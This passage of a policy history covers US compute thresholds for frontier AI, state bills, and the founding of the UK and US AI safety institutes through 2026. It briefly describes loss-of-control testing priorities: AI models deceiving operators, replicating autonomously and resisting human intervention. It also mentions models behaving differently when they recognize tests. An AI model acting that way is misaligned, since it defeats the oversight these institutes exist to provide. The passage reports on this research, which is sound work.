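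The Commerce Department kept the power to ask the same questions but lost the instruction to use it. BIS had relied on authority that an older order, 13603, delegated to the department, and Trump did not include that order in his list of revocations. As of July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act; Republicans and the industry had regarded Biden's use of it on AI companies as overreach. The companies still felt pressure to cooperate, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after negotiating with the government.

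### The number in later bills

Before leaving office, the Biden administration used the figure once more in its AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export-control rule that placed requirements on "controlled models" above 10^26 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). That May, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, which left no federal rule containing the number. State legislators also used the threshold, and each added a second test based on money.

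| Text | Which models it covered | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California), vetoed in September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or a covered model that someone had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 | Training cost above $100 million, or above $10 million for the fine-tuning |
| RAISE Act (New York), as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or a smaller model trained on the outputs of one that large | Training cost above $100 million, or above $5 million for the smaller model |
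| SB 53 (California), signed in September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | For the heavier duties, annual revenue above $500 million |

New York's 2026 chapter amendment replaced the cost test with California's revenue test, and Utah's HB 286, a bill from the same year, also paired 10^26 with revenue of $500 million. In July 2026 the threshold reappeared at the federal level in a House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

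A cost test, like a compute test, measures the size of a training run. Clark estimates that 10^26 operations cost about $69 million in 2024, so $100 million bought 1.4 × 10^26, and the cost limit was already slightly higher than the compute limit. If the price of computing halves, $100 million buys 2.9 × 10^26. As computing gets cheaper, a law that requires both conditions covers fewer models of a given size each year, even if no one amends it. This spares developers some paperwork, but better algorithms meanwhile make models of any given size more capable.

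A test based on a company's revenue exempts universities and small firms, but it also exempts a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing. SB 53 partly closes that gap by placing some lighter duties on every developer above the 10^26 threshold, whatever its revenue.

The later drafters almost certainly copied the number. SB 53 repeats the executive order's phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". New York's original text has "computational operations", with integer and floating-point operations as examples in parentheses, which matches the wording of a rule that BIS proposed nine months earlier and that never took effect.

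The reuse of 10^26 in state bills is good evidence that the number came from the order, but poor evidence of who brought it to Sacramento or Albany. A legislator's aide could have found the order in the Federal Register without a think tank's help. The campaign groups behind the bills also did not have to win the argument for 10^26 again. Companies had already answered a survey based on it, and a state that chose another figure would have had to defend its choice and would have covered a different set of companies from its neighbors. These reasons for keeping the number apply whether or not it is the right one. Revoking the order ended the duty to report, but other drafters could still use its definition, which they found convenient. Models on the market began to meet that definition only after the duty had ended.

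### How many models cross the line

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted two publicly available models above 10^26 operations and about 30 above 10^25, the EU's threshold. They then forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |

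The forecast starts from the total compute the world will use for AI. Past data suggested that this total would grow by a factor of 6.3 a year, and a separate analysis suggested 3.4. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1. They assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

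Several of these steps are guesses, and they acknowledge this about the weights. Their database lists only notable models, which biases the count downward. But some of the models will come from Chinese developers who never offer them in the United States or Europe, so an American or European rule would not apply to them.

Epoch AI projects a similar growth pattern, with around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, which it estimates at about 5 × 10^26, only five times the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that these outside estimates are limited by how much information developers make public.

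A rule that covered a handful of companies in 2024 could cover dozens of models by 2028. That matters to a regulator with a small staff, but less to a state that only wants each developer to publish a document, because one company may own many of the models.

### Whether compute is the right thing to count

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the model developer Cohere, published the best-known criticism of these thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called them shortsighted and likely to fail. She pointed out that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. A threshold set too high, she wrote, becomes "decorative". She also thought that officials were worrying about hypothetical future models while the ones already in use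 were doing harm.

Her evidence that size is a poor guide came from public rankings of open models. Cohere's Aya 23 8B easily outperformed the much older BLOOM 176B, despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. Better data and training methods explain most such results. The comparison shows that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but a regulator looking for the most dangerous new model needs to know whether a small model can match the largest ones of its own generation, and the comparison doesn't show that it can.

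The 10^26 threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, as estimated, they are worth a factor of 16 over the three years from October 2023 to October 2026. A developer could then match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's lower threshold.

GovAI, whose researchers had helped to propose compute thresholds, published the first full defense of them after the order. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities and an even cruder one for its risks, but argued that Hooker had misunderstood the purpose of thresholds. They thought regulators should use a threshold as an initial filter, to identify which models to examine and require their developers to study the risks. Tests of what a model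 can do should then determine which precautions it needs. Compute suits the first step because, unlike test results or user numbers, it is available before the model exists.

On this view, a harmless model above the line is a small problem, because its developer only has to fill in some forms. BIS estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. Dangerous models below the line are the serious problem, because the filter misses them. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures, though they saw reasons both to raise it and to lower it.

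Their advice on what to count has held up less well. They recommended counting only pre-training, the main training run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute and at most about 14 percent, excluding one small robotics model. They also reported that improvements after pre-training could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like an unimproved one trained with up to 2 × 10^26, while its official count would barely change.

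Developers have since put much more compute into this later stage. News outlets declared in late 2024 that scaling up pre-training was no longer worthwhile, and the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm it, though Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued that the race wasn't over. Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5, the more capable successor, had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting better results by further training a smaller base model.

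SB 53 partly accounts for this by also counting compute from fine-tuning and other later training. It doesn't count the compute a model uses while answering, which Hooker said can also change the model's risks dramatically.

She proposed a threshold that would adjust each year to a percentile of newly released models and use an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Kumar and Manning tested a related rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. By their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year instead of a growing number. But a developer starting a training run could not be sure whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its rivals did in the meantime. Biden's order had avoided this problem by letting the Commerce Department revise a fixed number, but Trump revoked the order before the department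 had changed the number. California kept the fixed number in the statute. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the legislature would have to vote on any change.

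## How outside researchers helped to found the UK AI Safety Institute

While officials in Washington were drafting a reporting requirement, the British government decided to test the most capable models itself. It hired researchers from universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and asked developers to give those researchers access to their models. The AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2023, grew out of a taskforce that had started with a different purpose and changed direction in less than two months that spring.

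### The white paper and the first taskforce

In March 2023 a UK government white paper proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles would have no statutory backing at first. Ministers rejected a new AI regulator because they thought it would conflict with the work of existing ones, and they cited an official review that had warned against regulating too early.

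Ministers did plan a central team to watch for risks that no single regulator covered. In one sentence of the plan, they assigned the team to monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, giving as examples AI biosecurity risks and existential risks from artificial general intelligence. Existential risks threaten humanity's survival, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any task a human can. In the next paragraph, ministers explained that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating a certain amount of risk.

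British organizations that worked on catastrophic risk noticed the sentence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a response in which a researcher quoted it with approval and looked forward to advising the government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that it was pleased ministers saw a possible need to treat foundation models separately (*Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, 2023). Both groups were reacting to a published text, so their responses don't show whether they had helped to shape it.

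Ministers had also announced a taskforce on foundation models that month. The UK government's April 24 press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, describes a mainly economic project. The money would go into infrastructure and purchases for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Britain would gain "sovereign" capability and become a science and technology superpower by 2030. Ministers also wanted the taskforce to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but they presented safety chiefly as a way to persuade businesses and the public to trust and adopt the technology.

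### From adoption to safety testing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, issued an open letter on March 22 calling for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to Skidelsky's *FrankenTech* (2023), hundreds of technology leaders signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter came out a month before the April press release and had no apparent influence on it.

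Ian Hogarth, a London investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic, also signed. In an April essay for the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth (2023) accused a few companies of racing, without oversight, toward a technology that could destroy humanity. By his count, fewer than 100 people at the main AGI laboratories in 2021 were working on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human ones. He asked governments to control access to the most advanced chips and to question company heads under oath. He also sketched a regime that would allow the most ambitious research only inside one highly secure facility, which he called the Island. He complained that only private companies could access the models in their raw form, before safeguards, but he did not propose a state testing laboratory.

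On May 24, 2023, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who agreed to work closely with the taskforce. According to *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by the UK government and the companies, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Two months earlier, a plan for a monitoring team had included existential risk as an example. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and all three executives signed it. It was the best-known warning of that year, but it came too late to have influenced the wording of the joint statement.

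In June the government announced a global summit on AI safety, and on June 18 it appointed Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, still mentions AI's opportunities but names safety research in the run-up to the summit as a key focus. By then, the companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Official descriptions of the body's work changed as follows.

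| Date in 2023 | Name | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | Foundation Model Taskforce | Build national capability and spread safe, reliable AI through the economy and public services |
| May 24 | Foundation Model Taskforce | Improve public services with the companies' help, and develop approaches to safety that inform other countries |
| June 18 | Foundation Model Taskforce | Lead safety research before the summit while seizing AI's opportunities |
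| September 7 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Build a research team inside government that can evaluate risks from the most advanced models |
| November 2 | AI Safety Institute | Test new models before and after release, and do safety research |

As late as September, the technology department reminded the UK Parliament that the £100 million was for helping the country adopt safe AI. In November, the department split the work: the institute took safety research and testing, while the department's policy staff kept the job of finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening national capability (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

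### Who carried the idea inside government

Matt Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chaired a government agency for high-risk research, advised Sunak and the technology secretary on the taskforce until the government found a chair for it. He then became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board.

Nitarshan Rajkumar was a doctoral student in AI at Cambridge who had earlier worked at Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) describes him as the only frontier AI researcher in a department of about 1,500 civil servants when Hogarth arrived in June. According to that report, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, recruited him in April. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) instead reports that he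 advised the department and its predecessor for two years before he left in August 2024, which would put him in government before the release of ChatGPT. When he left, Hogarth credited him with doing "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen. Hogarth was sharing credit that he could have kept, and he had written much the same in the progress report a year before, so the praise was probably more than courtesy to a departing colleague.

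Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. Ollie Ilott, who had run Sunak's domestic private office, became the taskforce's director. An outsider who had a program but no ally in Downing Street would probably have spent those months trying to find an ally there.

Hogarth also had a conflict of interest, so he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. He gave up his Anthropic stake when the company was worth around $4 billion. By May 2026, Anthropic could be worth $900 billion, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

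### Researchers, partners and advisers

Hogarth's progress report of September 7 covers his first 11 weeks. In that time, he wrote, the department's combined experience at the frontier of AI rose from three years, all of them Rajkumar's, to more than 50. This is a crude measure of expertise, and the report gives no headcount, but a team with that much experience could start work on tests before the summit.

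Some of the new staff had worked at Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Others came from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety or the Center for Human-Compatible AI, outside groups that study how to keep advanced AI under control. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, who led a Cambridge group that worked partly on alignment, helped plan the research.

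The taskforce also announced partnerships with these organizations:

- ARC Evals, a nonprofit since renamed METR, had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. It would help to assess risks just beyond the current frontier.
- Redwood Research and a RAND team under Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton would contribute to the same work. Alstott gave his Senate testimony on compute thresholds 12 days after the report appeared.
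- The Center for AI Safety would help the taskforce to deal with the wider scientific community.
- The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on new forms of governance, lent its two co-founders to design tests of social effects.
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, would study how advanced AI affects computer security.

Three of the advisory board's seven members came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The two AI researchers were Bengio and Paul Christiano, a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center who had run a language model alignment team at OpenAI. The other members were Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior family doctor.

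By October 11, Downing Street was planning to propose a permanent institute at the summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2 (Alvarez Pineiro, 2023, *Downing Street to pitch AI Safety Institute at global summit*). Ten countries signed a plan to test the next generation of models with the leading companies, according to GovInsider's *The UK's AI Safety Summit*. The governments also agreed to a report on the state of the science, modeled on the reports of the UN's climate panel, and Britain chose Bengio to chair it.

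The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on the second day of the summit, with Hogarth still in the chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes executives at seven large AI companies welcoming the institute, and announces partnerships with Singapore and with a US institute then being set up.

### Effective altruists, company executives or the prime minister

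Sunak's wish for Britain to lead in AI is the easiest motive to document, because it appears in the earliest announcements and in almost every later one. He could also act on it by finding money and calling a summit. But before the spring's warnings reached him, that ambition had produced the April taskforce, a program to build and adopt AI. National ambition explains why the government acted, and why it did so internationally, but not why its purpose changed to safety testing.

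The companies' warnings fit the change better. Sunak met the three executives between the April and June announcements, and the official record of that meeting is the earliest of these announcements to mention existential threats. In 2026 he told the New York Times that the executives had said AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security, and that the pace "was surprising even to them". The Star traces the institute to that meeting. The meeting may have given the institute its purpose, but it did not create the organization, which already had a name, a budget and an adviser.

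Sunak's memory may also favor the companies. ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, considered his application to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). This gives him a reason to remember the company's advice as important, though it is not evidence about his motives in 2023. The companies' help also mattered practically, because without their permission the taskforce would have had no unreleased models to test. The government could therefore hardly have designed the institute against their wishes.

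Critics at the time saw a network linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some of its largest donors consider AI catastrophe a top priority. Two days before the summit, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by The Citizens, a campaigning journalism nonprofit. It cited a Politico story that had raised concerns about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak. According to The Citizens, Krueger had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to effective altruism, and Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time. The Citizens argued that focusing on extreme future risks would distract from the harm AI was already doing, and that this suited the large companies.

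The dates are a problem for this account of how the taskforce changed direction. The taskforce presented Krueger and Christiano in September, almost three months after ministers had announced the turn to safety. Either could have advised someone privately before then, but The Citizens doesn't report that. Much of its article also concerns company ties, such as the investment of DeepMind's co-founders in Clifford's firm and Google's grants to Mila, which support the idea of industry influence at least as well as that of effective altruist influence.

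The evidence that outside researchers influenced the institute is much stronger for its choice of what to test. The Frontier AI Taskforce described its partner ARC Evals as a specialist in models' "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning roughly whether a model could copy itself and keep going without human help. In November, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed loss of control as one of four testing priorities, with the examples of deceiving human operators, "autonomously replicating" and adapting to human attempts to intervene. ARC Evals had proposed such tests earlier, the government's wording is close to its own, and the partnership shows that it had access to the Taskforce. AI companies had also used ARC Evals' tests, so the phrase could have reached the government through them, but it would still have started with a small nonprofit.

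Without these groups, the government would have had few other sources of expertise. It noted in the same paper that few private organizations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most of this testing took place inside the companies. A taskforce that relied on company staff would have had a weaker claim to independence. GCHQ could have supplied expertise on cyberattacks, but probably not on whether a model deceives its operators. Without the outside researchers, the institute would probably have opened later and paid less attention to loss of control.

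Each account partly fits Hogarth, who was an investor with friends in the companies, had signed a campaign group's letter, and was appointed by Sunak. The government has not said who suggested him, but it could plausibly have been Clifford, who was advising on the taskforce during the search. Ministers had announced the taskforce as an economic project eight weeks before they chose Hogarth to run it. He had written a widely read essay on human extinction, so they must have known about his concerns. They gave him a research team but did not adopt the policies in his essay.

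### Testing by permission

Under its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, has no responsibility for decisions to release a model and will not certify any system as safe. Companies share information with it voluntarily. Parliament never passed a law to create it, so a minister could close it or change its purpose without a vote.

In February 2025 the Labour government, elected in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to its launch announcement, the institute was to study everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. By May 2026, The Star described it as working on cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behavior, and researching whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. This list no longer included bias but still included the extreme risks that had concerned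 the outside researchers.

The institute had about 100 employees by then and £360 million of government money. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year, although the British sum probably covers several years. The British institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. But its researchers still don't learn how companies train their models, and it shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies.

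In September 2026 the institute disclosed that Anthropic was giving no organization outside the United States access to a newer model, Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, press reports that month suggested that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

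A law could require developers to submit their models for testing, though Britain might struggle to enforce it against American companies that had orders from their own government. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In his October speech, Narayan offered changes to another measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, his aims include having serious incidents and near misses reported and protecting organizations from "loss-of-control" risks.

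Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the incident reports might come only from the operators of essential services that an AI system had harmed. Later that month, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. By the end of November, its directors were writing to the third prime minister since its launch (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and it was still a research organization inside a government department.

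## How the US AI Safety Institute was set up and what it became

The Biden administration announced an American AI safety institute on November 1, 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit and two days after the president signed Executive Order 14110. Without a vote in Congress, the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, an agency known for measurement and technical standards, and gave it work that the order had already assigned to the department. This let the institute start quickly, but it also meant that a later Commerce secretary could rename it or change its job, and the Trump administration has since done both.

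### Tasks from the order, models by agreement

In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), Raimondo's Department of Commerce said it wanted the institute to focus on evaluating the most advanced models. The institute would also help develop standards for safety, security and testing, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for new risks. The next day, NIST (2023) called for members of a consortium that would develop evaluation methods. ANSI (2023), the private body that coordinates American standards, described the aim as a "new measurement science". A year later, the Department of Commerce counted about 280 consortium members.

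Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly had advised on economic policy in Biden's White House, and Tabassi came from NIST.

Section 4.2 of the order required developers to report the results of their own tests but not to hand over their models, so the institute had to ask for access to the models. In August 2024 it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the government-technology publication MeriTalk, and by the order's first anniversary it had finished testing one new advanced model before release.

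### Who asked for it and who joined it

Before November 2023, outside organizations had asked for testing more clearly than for an institute to do it. Alstott had proposed a body with power over developers, as had Anderljung and colleagues, rather than a voluntary testing body in a standards agency. One early public appeal for NIST came from Anthropic, a developer, which urged Congress in April 2023 to spend much more on the agency's work on measuring AI. The nearest precedent for the institute's name and form was Downing Street's plan for a permanent institute, which had been public for three weeks by November 2023. Outside organizations had helped to make testing a respectable idea, but there is little sign that any of them designed the US institute.

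AI safety organizations had more influence through the people who joined the institute. In April 2024 Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano, an adviser to the British taskforce, as its head of AI safety. At OpenAI he had helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings of their answers, which the company later used for ChatGPT.

Christiano's appointment was contentious before Raimondo made it. VentureBeat reported in March, from anonymous sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign because they thought his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. These accounts don't show how many employees objected. Christiano's views on extreme risk were unusual for a NIST official. In 2023 he had put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent, a figure based on personal judgement rather than the repeatable measurement NIST is known for.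 But the order had listed the evasion of human control among the dangers of AI, and few people had spent as long as he had working out how to test a model for it.

### The attempt to write it into law

Supporters of the institute tried to write it into law in 2024. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which the Commerce Committee approved in July. In September the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would have authorized a similar center without the word "safety" in its name.

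In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, sent congressional leaders a letter from more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities. The signers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked for a law before the end of the year. Advocacy groups and developers could agree on this because the bills imposed no duties on developers. The bills would give the groups a permanent body with expert staff, and the companies a federal partner that could test their models but not fine them.

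Neither chamber voted on its bill, and both bills lapsed when the new Congress met in January 2025. Little time remained after the November election, but its result was probably the bigger obstacle. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Ted Cruz, who was about to take over the Senate Commerce Committee, had spent the autumn attacking RAND for helping to write it. Republican leaders had little reason to give permanent status to an institute that existed to carry out that order.

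### The renaming in June 2025

When Trump revoked the order, the institute lost its list of tasks but continued to exist, because the Commerce Department had created it. Kelly left in February 2025. The same month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. The institute was bound to have many of them, because it had been hiring for only a year.

On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him complaining about "censorship and regulations" and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute's standards were all voluntary, so it had never been able to limit innovators.

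CAISI's new task list removed some items and added others. Lutnick told it to help companies write voluntary standards against cyberattacks and the misuse of biology and chemistry, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It would also check foreign AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and guard against what the administration regarded as overregulation by foreign governments. The list does not include authenticating AI-generated content or mention loss of control.

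The change was less severe for organizations worried about engineered pandemics than the new name suggested, because the center could still test whether unreleased models could help with biological weapons. People who wanted the government to study bias or false content lost more.

### The agreements of May 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from other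 agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as far ahead of other models in cybersecurity. The announcement alarmed governments, banks and utility companies. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* links the timing of the agreements to that alarm. The article also notes that the administration had promised the previous July to work with companies on vetting models for security risks.

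The promise had been in writing for more than nine months when the three companies signed, which suggests that Mythos hurried them. But the center could not have carried out 40 evaluations in the four weeks after Mythos appeared. It was using the method that Kelly's staff had established in 2024, in which companies voluntarily give access to their models before release, and Mythos gave more companies a reason to agree. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that Microsoft agreed because testing builds trust and helps the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks.

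### The testing order of June 2026

In late May the White House prepared to go further, inviting AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order on testing frontier models. It canceled the event after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, relays a report that Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. On June 2 he signed a nearly identical order.

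The signed order made two notable changes to the May draft. It cut the maximum time the government could have a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners from 90 days to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days, so they got 60 of the 76 days they had asked the White House to cut. The order also added the Commerce secretary to the officials whom the government must consult.

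In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified set of standard tests for models' cyber abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to offer developers a voluntary framework. Developers that join talk to the government about models they are still building. The NSA decides whether a model is covered, and the government can use a covered model for up to 30 days. Selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, then get early access so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers do.

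The order rules out a mandatory license or permit. It treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August, Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that a White House official had told reporters the agencies finished the framework by the deadline.

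| | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety and trust in general, including the authentication of AI-generated content | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and foreign models | Advanced cyber abilities |
| Who leads | NIST | CAISI, within NIST | The NSA decides which models count, and the drafting agencies consult NIST |
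| What the public can see | Standards, guidance, and test environments for researchers | Evaluations are unclassified | The benchmark is classified |

Sacks's remark suggests that AI safety advocates had won. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, also called the signing a fairly major victory for the safety-minded people inside the administration, though he thought the order was a mistake. Outsiders had asked since at least 2023 for the government to test models before release, and the order includes that idea. But they had also wanted tests for biological weapons and loss of control, and many of them wanted a civilian body to run the tests in public view. Ball's colleague Samuel Hammond supported the order but would have preferred to rely on CAISI's expertise, because he thought a spy agency's approval might damage other countries' trust in American models.

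Mythos best explains the parts of the order that depart from the advocates' proposals. When a model is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, it becomes urgent to decide who may use it first, and the people in government who know most about such vulnerabilities work at the NSA, which operates in secret. Officials might still have arranged early access to a model like Mythos without the advocates. But the president had shown no interest in such an order during his first year back in office, and he had canceled the signing because he found the order too restrictive. It is hard to see why he would have gone ahead twelve days later, or at all, if Mythos had not existed.

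The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA's double role. The agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the standard, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It acknowledges that adding another assessor would take more time.

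### A bill, a third name and no director

Three weeks after the signing, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a new bill by Obernolte that would put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress had provided for 2026. Obernolte called the sum insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favored more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would both put the center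 into law and preempt many state AI laws, which made it much more contentious.

The administration hired a director for the center in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. Both directors had left by the time Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In late September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, and CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

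Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to the AP article, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and money. The center's annual budget is about an eighth of the British institute's.

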